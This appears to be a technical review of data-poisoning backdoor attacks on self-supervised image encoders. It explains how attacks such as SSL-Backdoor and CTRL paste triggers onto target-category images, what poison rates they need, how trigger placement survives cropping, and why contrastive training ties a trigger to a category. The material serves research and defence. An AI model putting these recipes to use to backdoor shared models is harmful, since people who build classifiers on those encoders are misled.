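# Data poisoning of self-supervised vision encoders trained on unlabeled images

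## How encoders learn from unlabeled images, and what a poisoner wants

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that other systems can use as input. Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without human labels, on a task derived from the images themselves. Labeling is the expensive part of building most datasets, so skipping it lets developers train on very large collections, which they often gather from the web. In data poisoning, an attacker inserts altered examples into the training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker who poisons an encoder usually wants to create a backdoor. The backdoored encoder works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, the encoder gives it features close to those of a category the attacker has picked.

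Saha, Tejankar and colleagues demonstrated such a backdoor in encoders trained on images alone (*Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, 2021), using an attack now known as SSL-Backdoor. Several more attacks followed. Dai, Gao and colleagues tested six of them in the same setup (*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, 2026), and success ranged from chance level to nearly 100%, depending on the attack and the training method.

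### One image through SimCLR

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a good method to start with because most of its parts reappear elsewhere.

Given a photograph of a truck, SimCLR makes two views of it. Each is a random crop resized to the original dimensions, with random color changes and blur, and may be flipped left to right. One view might show the cab tinted blue, and the other most of the truck in gray. The encoder $f$, typically a ResNet convolutional network, turns each view into a feature vector $h$ (2,048 numbers for the common ResNet-50). A small second network, the projection head $g$, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers, and training compares the $z$ vectors.

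The truck goes through in a batch with other photographs. A batch of $N$ photographs gives $2N$ views. If $i$ and $j$ are the two views of the truck, the loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The numerator holds the positive pair, the two views of the truck. The denominator sums over the partner $j$ and the $2(N-1)$ views of other photographs in the batch, which serve as negatives. The fraction is the probability that a classifier would assign to the right partner if it had to pick that partner out of the whole batch, and the loss is low when that probability is high.

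The temperature, $\tau$, sets how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and some negative has 0.5. The partner weighs about 1.5 times as much as the negative at $\tau = 1$ and about 55 times as much at $\tau = 0.1$. Chen and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 and got their best accuracy at 0.1. They call this loss NT-Xent, though the general form is more commonly called InfoNCE.

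The formula doesn't refer to trucks, so a second truck in the same batch counts as a negative, just as a dog would. Truck photographs still end up near one another because the features that survive cropping and recoloring tend to be ones that trucks share. The choice of augmentation therefore matters a great deal. When Chen and colleagues used random crops alone, the network could match views almost perfectly but still learned poor features. They suspect that it matched views by their color histograms, since most crops of a photograph have similar colors. Random recoloring makes that method unreliable. A trigger is also an easy feature for two views to share, and no standard augmentation is designed to remove it.

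After training, the developer discards $g$ and keeps $f$. Chen and colleagues found that classifiers were more than ten percentage points more accurate when built on $h$ than on $z$. The loss removes from $z$ information that differs between views. In one test, a small network predicted how far an image had been rotated with 67.6% accuracy from $h$ but only 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%. Because the loss acts on $z$ but later users build on $h$, a poisoner's backdoor is useful only if it also affects $h$.

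### What the other methods change

SimCLR draws its negatives from the current batch, so it needs large batches. A batch of 8,192 photographs gives each pair 16,382 negatives. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) introduced MoCo, which removes the need for large batches by keeping a queue of vectors from recent batches to use as negatives. A second encoder computes these vectors, and its weights are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's. By default, each step keeps 99.9% of the second encoder's old weights and mixes in 0.1% of the main encoder's current weights. This slow change keeps vectors from different batches comparable. Most poisoning experiments use an improved version, MoCo v2.

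BYOL and SimSiam use no negatives. Their loss falls when two views of an image get similar vectors, so the encoder could minimize it by giving every image the same vector, a failure called collapse. In BYOL, described in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), one network receives the first view and uses an extra module, called a predictor, to predict a second network's output for the other view. The second network is again a slow average of the first, and no gradient flows through it. SimSiam, described in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), drops the slow average. Both views pass through the same encoder, but each update treats the output on one side as a constant (the "stop-gradient"). When Chen and He removed only the stop-gradient, accuracy on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.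 Both papers offer hypotheses about why their methods avoid collapse, but neither settles the question.

DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), recasts the task as self-distillation. A student network and a teacher network of the same design each output a probability distribution over a set of dimensions with no preassigned meaning. Training moves the student's distribution toward the teacher's, and the teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. The teacher receives only two large crops, each covering roughly half the image or more. The student also receives several small crops, so it has to match the teacher's output while seeing less of the image. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centering subtracts a running average so that no single dimension dominates, and sharpening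 keeps the distribution from going flat. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) classes DINO as non-contrastive and lists iBOT and DINOv2 among the models that built on it.

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a different method, the masked autoencoder (MAE). MAE cuts an image into a grid of patches, hides a random 75% of them, and runs the encoder on the rest. A small decoder then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches, and the loss is the mean squared error on those patches. The developer discards the decoder after training. MAE never compares two views of an image, so training does not directly push the encoder to give two crops of a truck the same features. It also hardly needs augmentation, since accuracy after fine-tuning was 84.0% with none and 84.9% with random crops.

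Papers on poisoning often use "contrastive learning" for everything from SimCLR to SimSiam. Strictly speaking, only SimCLR and MoCo are contrastive, because only they push the representations of different images apart, which matters to an attacker.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, gave names and exact definitions to the two pressures in the contrastive loss. They scale all vectors to length 1, so that every image becomes a point on a sphere in many dimensions. Alignment is the closeness of two views of one image. Uniformity is the evenness with which images spread over the sphere. As quantities to minimize, they are

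$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{2}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants and $f$ now stands for the whole path from image to unit vector. In the left-hand expression $x$ and $y$ are two views of one image; in the right-hand one they are independent draws from the data. The right-hand quantity is large when many points crowd together, and a perfectly even spread minimizes it.

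Their main theorem links these ideas to the loss that developers actually use. As the number of negatives $M$ goes to infinity, the contrastive loss minus $\log M$ converges to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top}f(y)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

with $x^-$ standing for a negative. The first term reaches its minimum exactly when all views of each image coincide. Perfectly uniform encoders minimize the second, if any exist. On a finite dataset no encoder can be perfect on both counts, since perfect alignment puts all the views of an image on a single point and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. Real training is a compromise.

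Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, see alignment as helpful to the poisoner because it can tie a trigger to the image content beside it. But uniformity pushes the poisoned images away from one another, which they think may weaken the tie. They also apply the idea of uniformity to SimSiam, crediting the stop-gradient with spreading images apart. This is a looser use of the term, because SimSiam's loss contains nothing that pushes images apart.

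### From encoder to classifier

An encoder outputs vectors, not class labels. To get a classifier, someone runs labeled images through the frozen encoder and trains a single linear layer on the resulting vectors. This linear probe takes little compute and is the standard test of an encoder's quality. The alternative is fine-tuning, which updates the encoder's weights along with the new layer. MAE depends on fine-tuning more than the other methods do. The default model from He and colleagues reached 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning.

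A pretrained encoder can be turned into a useful classifier with few labels. With 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 images per category, a fine-tuned SimCLR ResNet-50 had the right category among its top five guesses 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for supervised training on the same labels. Needing fewer labels is the commercial reason for pretraining, and it means that many classifiers can be built on one encoder by people who never had access to the images it was trained on.

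Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a backdoor. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), Li and colleagues tested their attack, CTRL, on a SimCLR encoder and compared updating only the classifier with fine-tuning the full model. At one trigger strength, the attack's success rates under the two methods differed by just 2.2 points.

### What the attacker can do

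Most later work follows the attack model that Saha and colleagues set out. The attacker posts altered images where a scraper may pick them up, and some land in a training set. The attacker supplies no labels, does not control training, and need not know the network's architecture, optimizer or settings. The developer pretrains an encoder on the collected images. Someone, possibly at another organization, then trains a linear classifier on the encoder's features using clean labeled images. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an image that will be given to this classifier, which returns the target category.

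Since the labeled images are clean, the attack can only work through the features. The probe learns which region of feature space corresponds to trucks. If the trigger moves a dog image's features into that region, even a correctly trained probe will classify the image as a truck.

Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker can collect reference images, which are pictures of the target category from public sources. The attacker therefore knows what those images show, information the training procedure lacks. Other attacks assume a stronger attacker. For example, *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) notes that BadEncoder requires control of the training process, which is a different threat from image insertion.

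### Why changing labels is no longer an option

In the classic backdoor attack on a supervised classifier, the attacker pastes a small patch on pictures of dogs, cats and ships, labels them all "truck", and adds them to the training set. The patch is the only feature these pictures share that predicts the label, so the classifier learns to predict "truck" for images with the patch.

In an unlabeled collection, a poisoner can't relabel a patched dog as a truck. The loss only compares views of the image with each other or with views of other images. Saha and colleagues tested a similar attack by putting a patch on 5% of the training images, chosen at random across categories, and pretraining MoCo v2 on the result. On test images with the patch, average accuracy was 41.7%, against 46.6% for a clean encoder. They attribute the modest effect to the patch appearing in many categories, which keeps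 the model from associating it strongly with any one. When they patched a tenth as many images, all from a single category, accuracy on patched test images fell by nearly as much (from 47.0% to 42.5%), and many of the misclassified images were assigned to that category.

The attacker therefore has to link the trigger to the target category through the content of the images. If the category is trucks, the attacker can put the trigger on real pictures of trucks, or place a truck and the trigger side by side in one picture. The closest equivalent in supervised learning is the clean-label attack, which leaves labels correct. In that attack, the label "truck" ties every poisoned truck to every clean one during training, whereas a self-supervised encoder has only its own tendency to represent trucks similarly. Models that train on images with captions are easier to poison because the attacker can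 write the caption. Dai and colleagues liken this to manipulating labels, so they exclude it from their comparison.

### Different aims

A backdoor is meant to work on any image to which the attacker adds the trigger, including images created after the poisoning. Some attackers instead want one particular photograph, unaltered, to be misclassified. PoisonedEncoder, a 2022 attack, attempts this by splicing the chosen photograph together with reference images. It needs no trigger at test time, but the attacker has to choose the photograph in advance, and success on that photograph doesn't show whether the attack would work on others. An attacker might also want to make the encoder worse for everybody. Such sabotage shows up in the first accuracy test and raises separate questions, so it can be set aside.

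### Datasets and scores

Most of the evidence comes from two small benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equal categories, including truck, a common target category. ImageNet-100 has about 130,000 training images from 100 randomly selected categories of ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Image size can differ between experiments on ImageNet-100. The usual crop for ImageNet models is 224 by 224 pixels, but the CTRL experiments shrink the images to 64 by 64. Both benchmarks are much smaller than the collections that prompt concern about poisoning. He and colleagues, for example, trained one version of MoCo on 940 million Instagram images.

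The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target category. With ten equal categories, a classifier that ignored the trigger would still score about 10%, since a tenth of the images belong to the target category. Sun and colleagues measured between 9.97% and 10.37% for clean encoders on CIFAR-10, and close to 1% on ImageNet-100. In their tests, SSL-Backdoor scored similarly against SimSiam on both datasets, with 12.89% on CIFAR-10 and 13.10% on ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-10 result is barely above the clean baseline, while the ImageNet-100 result is about thirteen times the baseline, though the attack still failed on most images.

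Saha and colleagues report counts of false positives instead, meaning images from other categories that the classifier puts in the target category. Their ImageNet-100 test set has 50 images per category, so 4,950 images could become false positives. The average of 461 for MoCo v2 is about 9% of those.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on images without the trigger. A successful backdoor keeps it close to a clean encoder's, so accuracy tests do not reveal the attack. When Sun and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with their own method, BLTO, SimCLR's clean accuracy fell from 90.36% to 90.10%, while ASR rose to 91.27%.

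The poison rate is the share of poisoned images in the whole pretraining set, and the same rate can describe quite different attacks on different datasets. A rate of 1% is 500 images on CIFAR-10, or a tenth of one category, but on ImageNet-100 it equals an entire category. An attacker who only alters pictures of the target category already in the set therefore cannot exceed 1% on ImageNet-100, or roughly 0.1% on the full ImageNet. In their main experiments, Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of ImageNet-100 by patching about 650 images, half of the target category.

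## Patch triggers pasted on images of one category

A poisoner who cannot relabel images can still choose which images carry the trigger. SSL-Backdoor, the attack by Saha and colleagues, pastes the trigger only on real training images of the target category.

### Building and testing the backdoor

In one experiment, Saha and colleagues chose Rottweilers as the target category. The trigger was a 50-by-50-pixel square, made by enlarging a 4-by-4 grid of random colors until the colors blurred together. It covers about 5% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. They pasted it at random positions on about 650 images of Rottweilers, which made up half of the Rottweiler images in ImageNet-100 and 0.5% of the training set. They left all other images unchanged.

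The patches were placed at random only within a limited area of each image. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), who generated their poisons the same way in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, mention a margin of 25% of the image's width or height around the possible positions. The patch therefore lands in the middle part of the image, where cropping is less likely to cut it off.

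Saha and colleagues then pretrained a ResNet-18 on the poisoned set for 200 epochs with each of several methods, including MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF. BYOL pulls a view's features toward those of the other view of the same image. MSF (mean shift) extends BYOL by also pulling them toward the other view's nearest neighbors among stored features of other images.

They then froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe on clean labeled images, none of which had served as poisons. The probe used either 1% of the labels (about 13 images per category) or 10%. They ran the 5,000 validation images through the classifier twice, once unaltered and once with the square pasted on each, and counted how many of the 4,950 images from other categories it labeled "Rottweiler".

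### Results for ten pairs of category and trigger

Saha and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten target categories, each with its own colored square. With 1% of the labels, the squares produced an average of 461 false positives for MoCo v2 (about 9% of the 4,950 images), 1,442 for BYOL (about 29%) and 830 for MSF (about 17%). Clean encoders tested on the same patched images averaged between 13 and 23 false positives, less than 0.5%. The attack barely affected the other methods in the study, including MAE.

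On unpatched images the backdoored encoders were slightly more accurate than the clean ones, by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points on average.

False positives on patched images differ greatly between target categories, which the averages don't show. The table gives them for each category, at a poison rate of 0.5% and with a probe trained on 1% of the labels.

| Target category | MoCo v2 | BYOL | MSF |
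|---|---|---|---|
| Rottweiler | 458 (9%) | 966 (20%) | 14 (0.3%) |
| Tabby cat | 1,480 (30%) | 1,869 (38%) | 35 (0.7%) |
| Ambulance | 103 (2%) | 916 (19%) | 2,520 (51%) |
| Pickup truck | 96 (2%) | 378 (8%) | 334 (7%) |
| Laptop | 525 (11%) | 1,823 (37%) | 1,321 (27%) |
| Goose | 352 (7%) | 2,635 (53%) | 607 (12%) |
| Pirate ship | 466 (9%) | 1,045 (21%) | 1,435 (29%) |
| Gas mask | 235 (5%) | 3,682 (74%) | 1,309 (26%) |
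| Vacuum cleaner | 243 (5%) | 289 (6%) | 624 (13%) |
| American lobster | 653 (13%) | 820 (17%) | 103 (2%) |

Tabby cats account for almost a third of the MoCo v2 total, and without them the average drops to 7%. For BYOL, the rate ranges from 6% for vacuum cleaners to 74% for gas masks. Even the 6% slightly overstates the attack's effect, because the clean BYOL encoder already put 126 patched images in the vacuum cleaner category.

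Each square was paired with only one category, so the table can't show whether a weak result comes from the square or the category. How well a pair works also seems to depend on the training method, since the ambulance pair gave MSF its highest count and MoCo v2 its second lowest.

With Rottweiler as the target category, the backdoored MSF encoder's accuracy on patched images was 38.8%, compared with 53.9% for the clean one, a difference of about 750 images. Yet only 14 images were classified as Rottweilers. The poisoning had clearly changed how the encoder represents images with the square, but most of them were classified into categories the attacker had not chosen.

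The probe may be part of the explanation. With 10% of the labels instead of 1%, the Rottweiler count for MSF rose from 14 to 382, and the goose count from 607 to 3,379. Average false positives rose for all three methods, to 606 (12%) for MoCo v2, 1,872 (38%) for BYOL and 1,491 (30%) for MSF. A probe trained on thirteen pictures of a category can locate it only roughly in feature space. A better-trained probe may follow the category's region more closely, including the part containing the triggered images. If so, collecting more clean labels would make the attack stronger.

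An earlier version of the paper supports the same conclusion. In that version, Saha and colleagues patched every image of the target category and trained the probe on all the labels. Over five pairs, false positives averaged 2,383 for MoCo v2 (48%) and 3,292 for BYOL (67%). The paper prints a lower BYOL average, 2,463, which doesn't match its five results. For BYOL with Rottweiler as the target category, the count was 4,588 (93%). In all of these runs, the target category had more false positives than any other category.

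Later tests have been just as uneven. With nominally the same settings as the 2022 experiments, Tejankar and colleagues measured 14% for MoCo v2 and 42% for BYOL, while Dai and colleagues (2026) got 13% to 39% on CIFAR-10 and almost nothing on ImageNet-100.

### How many poisons the attack needs

Saha and colleagues varied the poison rate for MoCo v2. At 1%, which meant patching every image of the target category, the average was 1,683 false positives, or 34%. Halving the rate to 0.5% cut the average by almost three quarters, to the 461 reported above. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the backdoored encoder produced hardly more false positives than a clean one.

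Raising the poison rate from 0.5% to 1% doubles the number of poisons and leaves no unpatched pictures of the category. If every Rottweiler in the training set carries the square, the encoder has less opportunity to learn what the breed looks like without it, which could strengthen the link between the two. The 1% average also depends on which experiments are included, since the earlier version of the paper reports 1,058 for five pairs at the same poison rate and share of labels.

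Saha and colleagues suggest that in a much larger collection, with many more pictures per category, a few hundred poisons might be enough even though their share would be tiny. Their test on the full ImageNet gives this idea limited support. They patched all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweilers, which are only 0.1% of that dataset, and pretrained MoCo v2. The square then produced 1,013 false positives, a clear increase over the 52 for a clean encoder but only 2% of the 49,950 validation images from other categories. In the earlier ImageNet-100 experiments, the same method with the same square and about the same number of patched Rottweilers had reached 43%.

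The 2% measures only part of the square's effect. Accuracy on patched images was 5.6 points lower than the clean encoder's, a difference of about 2,800 images. The five categories with the most false positives were all dogs: Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, and the encoder seems to have associated the square with a group of similar breeds instead of just one. An attacker could use this if any dog breed would do, but it would be a nuisance if they needed "Rottweiler" specifically.

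Saha and colleagues also targeted a group of ten cat categories, from Persian cats to jaguars. They patched a tenth of the images in each, again 0.1% of ImageNet. On patched test images, five of the ten categories with the most false positives were cats, and the top three were Egyptian cat (1,538), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561). So the poisons need not make up a large part of any single category, but the attack is still far from reliable, because only about 5% of the test images were classified into those top three categories.

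The target category doesn't have to be in the original dataset. Tejankar and colleagues took 700 pictures of one category from Food101, a dataset of dishes, pasted the trigger patch on them and added them to ImageNet-100. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result with BYOL, then trained a classifier for the Food101 categories. False positives on patched food pictures rose from 28 with a clean encoder to 3,127 with the poisoned one, or 63% of the 5,000 possible, compared with 42% for BYOL in the standard setup. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the added category had no unpatched pictures to counteract the poisoned ones.

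### The same patch on random images

When Saha and colleagues patched a random 5% of ImageNet-100 instead, accuracy on patched test images fell by an average of about 5 points across the five squares they tried. Most of that average comes from the square used in the Rottweiler experiment, which lowered accuracy from 46.5% to 30.6%. The other four lowered it by about 2 points on average, and the one from the ambulance experiment did not lower it at all. Because these runs had no target category, the differences must come from the squares themselves or from chance variation between training runs. The same factors probably explain some of the variation in the targeted results. The ambulance square was also weak in the targeted experiments with MoCo v2, although it worked well with MSF.

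### What cropping does to a patch

A patch can influence training only if it appears in the views. Saha and colleagues found that the attack has almost no effect when only one of the two views contains the trigger, so its success depends on how often both crops include the patch.

A 112-pixel square crop covers a quarter of a 224-pixel square image, and its left edge can fall anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 112. A centered 50-pixel patch runs from pixel 87 to pixel 137, so the crop includes the patch's full width if the crop's left edge falls between 25 and 87, a range of 62 pixels out of 112, or about 55%. The same holds vertically, so the crop contains the whole patch with probability $0.554^2$, about 31%. Two independent crops both contain it about 9% of the time.

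In general, for an image of side $W$, a crop of side $c$ and a centered patch of side $s$,

$$P(\text{whole patch in crop}) = \left(\frac{c-s}{W-c}\right)^2 \quad \text{for } s \le c \le \frac{W+s}{2}$$

A square crop at least 137 pixels wide, or 37% of the image's area, always contains a centered 50-pixel patch, and many training crops are larger than that. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, the CTRL paper, used crops covering 20% to 100% of the image. If every area in that range is equally likely and the crops are square, about 89% of crops contain the whole patch, and both views contain it about 79% of the time. A 112-pixel crop is therefore more likely than a typical training crop to miss some of the patch.

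The patch's position makes a larger difference. With the 25% margin, a 112-pixel crop contains the whole patch between 25% and 31% of the time, depending on where the patch is. If the patch could be anywhere in the image, the average would be about 13%. A crop contains all of a patch in the corner only if it starts at the corner pixel, one of nearly 13,000 possible positions. About 20% of crops would include some piece of that patch, and the encoder may learn something from a piece, but not necessarily to recognize the full square.

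Li and colleagues, who developed CTRL, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with a small patch, 5 by 5 pixels in their example, placed either at random positions or always in the lower-right corner. With random positions, the attack success rate was 33% for SimCLR, 46% for BYOL and 53% for SimSiam. With the fixed corner, it was between 10.5% and 11.2%, no better than the 9.9% to 12.2% they measured for clean encoders. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 categories each, the rate for the corner patch was between 1.1% and 1.3%, where chance is 1%.

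They take this to confirm that augmentation damages patch triggers, and the calculation supports them. But fixing the patch's position also removes the variety of positions, which might matter separately. Testing a patch fixed in the center would settle the question, since it survives cropping well but doesn't move between images. Variety is probably the smaller factor, because random cropping already changes where the patch appears in each view.

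The best patch size may depend on more than cropping. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) examines a related kind of model, which uses contrastive training to group images without labels. On test images with the trigger, a clean model was 89.0% accurate. Poisoning with a 50-pixel patch lowered accuracy the most, to 73.3%, compared with 82.9% for a 40-pixel patch and 79.4% for a 60-pixel patch. The paper suggests that cropping, resizing and color changes weaken the smaller patch, and that the larger one may interfere with the picture's content.

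Cropping doesn't explain why smaller patches would be weaker, because a crop is more likely to contain the whole patch when the patch is small. On a 224-pixel image, a 112-pixel crop contains all of a centered 40-pixel patch about 41% of the time, compared with 31% for a 50-pixel patch and 22% for a 60-pixel patch. If small patches are weaker, the likelier reason is that they take up less of each view, so the encoder can match the views by other features.

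An attacker could also paste several copies of the patch so that almost every crop contains at least one. Tejankar and colleagues tried this on a vision transformer trained with MoCo v3, using five copies that together covered about a quarter of the image. The average number of false positives rose from 1,709 with one patch to 1,997 with five. The gain is modest for such a conspicuous change, perhaps because a single patch near the center already appears in most crops.

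## Why training for invariance learns the trigger

An encoder can link a colored square to Rottweilers even though its training data contains no breed names. The loss only rewards the encoder for giving similar features to two views of the same picture, a property called invariance. There are two explanations of how training for invariance creates the link.

In the first case, one random crop keeps the square and cuts off most of the dog, while the other keeps the dog and misses the square. Training makes the features of the two views more similar, which moves the square's features toward the dog's. Sun and colleagues give this explanation in a footnote to their 2024 paper.

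In the second explanation, which Saha and colleagues prefer, both views contain the square. The dog may look quite different in each view, but the square hardly changes, so the encoder can easily match the views by detecting it. Only Rottweiler images contain the square during training, so the encoder learns to treat it as part of a Rottweiler's appearance. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* gives a similar explanation, in which a trigger that persists across views becomes a stable cue to an image's meaning.

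The second explanation is incomplete, because an encoder could detect the square and still represent it separately from Rottweilers. Something else must make the encoder represent the two similarly.

### The trigger in one view or in both

Saha and colleagues tested the first explanation by controlling which views carried the trigger. In the ordinary attack, both branches of MoCo v2 start from the patched image, and cropping determines how much of the patch remains in each. In their test, they gave the patched image to one randomly chosen branch and the same image without the patch to the other.

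A third version also added patched pictures from random categories, equal to another 0.5% of the training set, with the patch available to both branches. These pictures let the encoder learn the square's appearance without associating it with one category.

| Pretraining data | False positives on patched images | Accuracy on patched images |
|---|---|---|
| No poisons | 23 | 47.0% |
| Target category patched, both views | 461 | 42.5% |
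| Target category patched, one view | 52 | 47.2% |
| One view, plus random poisons in both views | 47 | 47.5% |

Limiting the trigger to one view removed about 93% of the attack's effect. If the attack worked through pairs with the trigger in only one view, this change should have made it stronger. Such pairs are also a minority in ordinary training, about 20% for a centered 50-pixel patch and the crop sizes from the CTRL experiments.

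However, the test covers only one kind of one-view pair. The branch without the patch still showed the same Rottweiler, so the encoder could match the views by the dog. This setup trains the encoder to ignore the square, just as random recoloring trains it to ignore color. The third version has a weakness too, because the random poisons may have diluted any link between the square and the target category by tying the square to many other categories.

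The experiment is therefore good evidence that SSL-Backdoor doesn't depend on one-view pairs, but it doesn't cover images where one crop contains only the trigger and the other only the target object.

### Encoders that do not compare views

If pulling views together creates the link, methods that don't do this should resist the attack. Saha and colleagues tested two older methods of this kind. Jigsaw trains a network to work out the arrangement of shuffled image tiles, and RotNet trains it to predict how far a picture has been rotated. With a probe trained on 1% of the labels, the poisoned encoders averaged 58 false positives for Jigsaw and 63 for RotNet, compared with 47 and 49 for clean encoders.

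However, both encoders were only about 20% accurate on clean images, while the poisoned MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF encoders reached 50% to 62%. An encoder that barely recognizes Rottweilers may not have a distinct region for them in its feature space that the trigger could become associated with.

A probe trained on 10% of the labels raised accuracy to 35% for Jigsaw and 41% for RotNet. They then produced 46 and 32 false positives, slightly fewer than clean encoders did. MoCo v2 averaged 606 false positives under the same conditions, but it was also 62% accurate. A fairer comparison would include a MoCo v2 encoder stopped early in training, when its accuracy was similarly low.

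RotNet did respond to the trigger. With the larger probe, poisoning lowered its accuracy on patched images from 34.6% to 26.6%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. This is probably because the square was pasted on upright and then rotated with the picture, so its pattern of colors revealed the rotation. If so, RotNet learned to recognize the square without associating it with the target category, which supports the idea that detection alone isn't enough.

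### How alignment can entangle trigger and category

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* offers a mathematical explanation of why training for invariance learns the trigger. The paper's attack, CTRL, uses a faint pattern across the whole image as its trigger, but the argument applies to any trigger that survives augmentation.

Let $x$ be a picture of a truck, $r$ the trigger and $x_*$ the truck picture with the trigger added. The argument assumes that the encoder mixes their features linearly:

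$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha)f(x) + \alpha f(r), \qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the trigger's share of the features. Let a plus sign mark the second view, and let $\langle a,b\rangle$ stand for the dot product of the features of $a$ and $b$. The similarity of the two views is then

$$\langle x_*,x_*^+\rangle = (1-\alpha)^2\langle x,x^+\rangle + \alpha^2\langle r,r^+\rangle + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big[\langle x,r^+\rangle + \langle r,x^+\rangle\big]$$

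The first term compares the truck in one view with the truck in the other, and the second does the same for the trigger. The bracketed cross terms compare the truck in one view with the trigger in the other.

For vectors of length 1, the first two terms sum to at most $(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.3$ that is 0.58, so a total similarity near 1 requires about 0.42 from the cross terms. Under these assumptions, the encoder can align the views closely only if the trigger's features resemble the truck's. The comparison between trigger and object that is central to the first explanation therefore also occurs when each view contains both.

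The paper turns this into a lower bound. Suppose training has made the similarity of the two views at least $1-\epsilon$, where a small $\epsilon$ means good alignment. Subtracting the largest possible values of the first two terms, and treating the two cross terms as equal, gives

$$f(x)^\top f(r) \ge 1-\frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now add the trigger to a picture $\tilde{x}$ from another category, such as a dog, and compare the result with a clean truck. The dog's own contribution averages about zero, because features spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere are mostly at right angles to one another. The trigger's contribution remains:

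$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_*)^\top f(x)] \ge \alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.23 at $\alpha = 0.3$ and peaks near 0.55 at $\alpha = 0.78$. At $\alpha = 0.95$ it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. When the trigger dominates, two poisoned views can match almost entirely through the trigger, whether or not the trigger resembles a truck. The peak equals $1-\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, so better alignment raises it. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5 or more, the bound is never positive.

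### What the linear model leaves out

The proof treats features as vectors of length 1 but doesn't rescale the mixture to that length. If the truck and trigger vectors are at right angles and $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture has length 0.71, and two identical mixtures have a dot product of only 0.5. The proof's alignment assumption rules this case out, so the trigger has to resemble the truck.

The loss that SimCLR actually uses depends on cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Two identical mixtures would have a similarity of 1 even if the truck and trigger vectors were at right angles. Alignment could therefore be perfect under this loss without any entanglement, so the proof partly assumes its conclusion.

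The model also holds $\alpha$ fixed, although training can change how strongly an encoder responds to a trigger. This matters for the one-view experiment. If only one view carries the trigger, the alignment assumption becomes

$$1-\epsilon \le (1-\alpha)f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha f(r)^\top f(x^+)$$

The same steps then give a lower bound of $\alpha-\epsilon$ on entanglement in the model. At $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.20, close to the 0.23 for two views, but Saha and colleagues measured 52 false positives in the one-view case and 461 in the two-view case.

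A changing $\alpha$ would explain the difference. When only one view has the trigger, the encoder can match the views better by ignoring it, which drives $\alpha$ toward zero. When both views have it, the trigger helps the encoder match them, so $\alpha$ can grow.

### Entanglement rises and then falls

The CTRL paper also measured entanglement directly. It took 800 clean images from each CIFAR-10 category and made ten augmented copies of each image, for 80,000 copies in total. It then added the trigger to 1,000 other images and found the 100 copies nearest to each in feature space. The entanglement ratio is the share of these neighbors that belong to the target category.

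As the trigger grew stronger in both the poisons and the test images, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate followed the same pattern but began to fall later, perhaps because triggered images can move some distance from the target category before the classifier stops assigning them to it. In a supervised attack, the success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there.

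This rise and fall matches the shape of the bound, but it is weak evidence for the linear model. Trigger strength is only a proxy for $\alpha$, and the curve could have a simpler cause. Weak triggers may give the encoder too little to learn, and strong ones may overwhelm the rest of the image.

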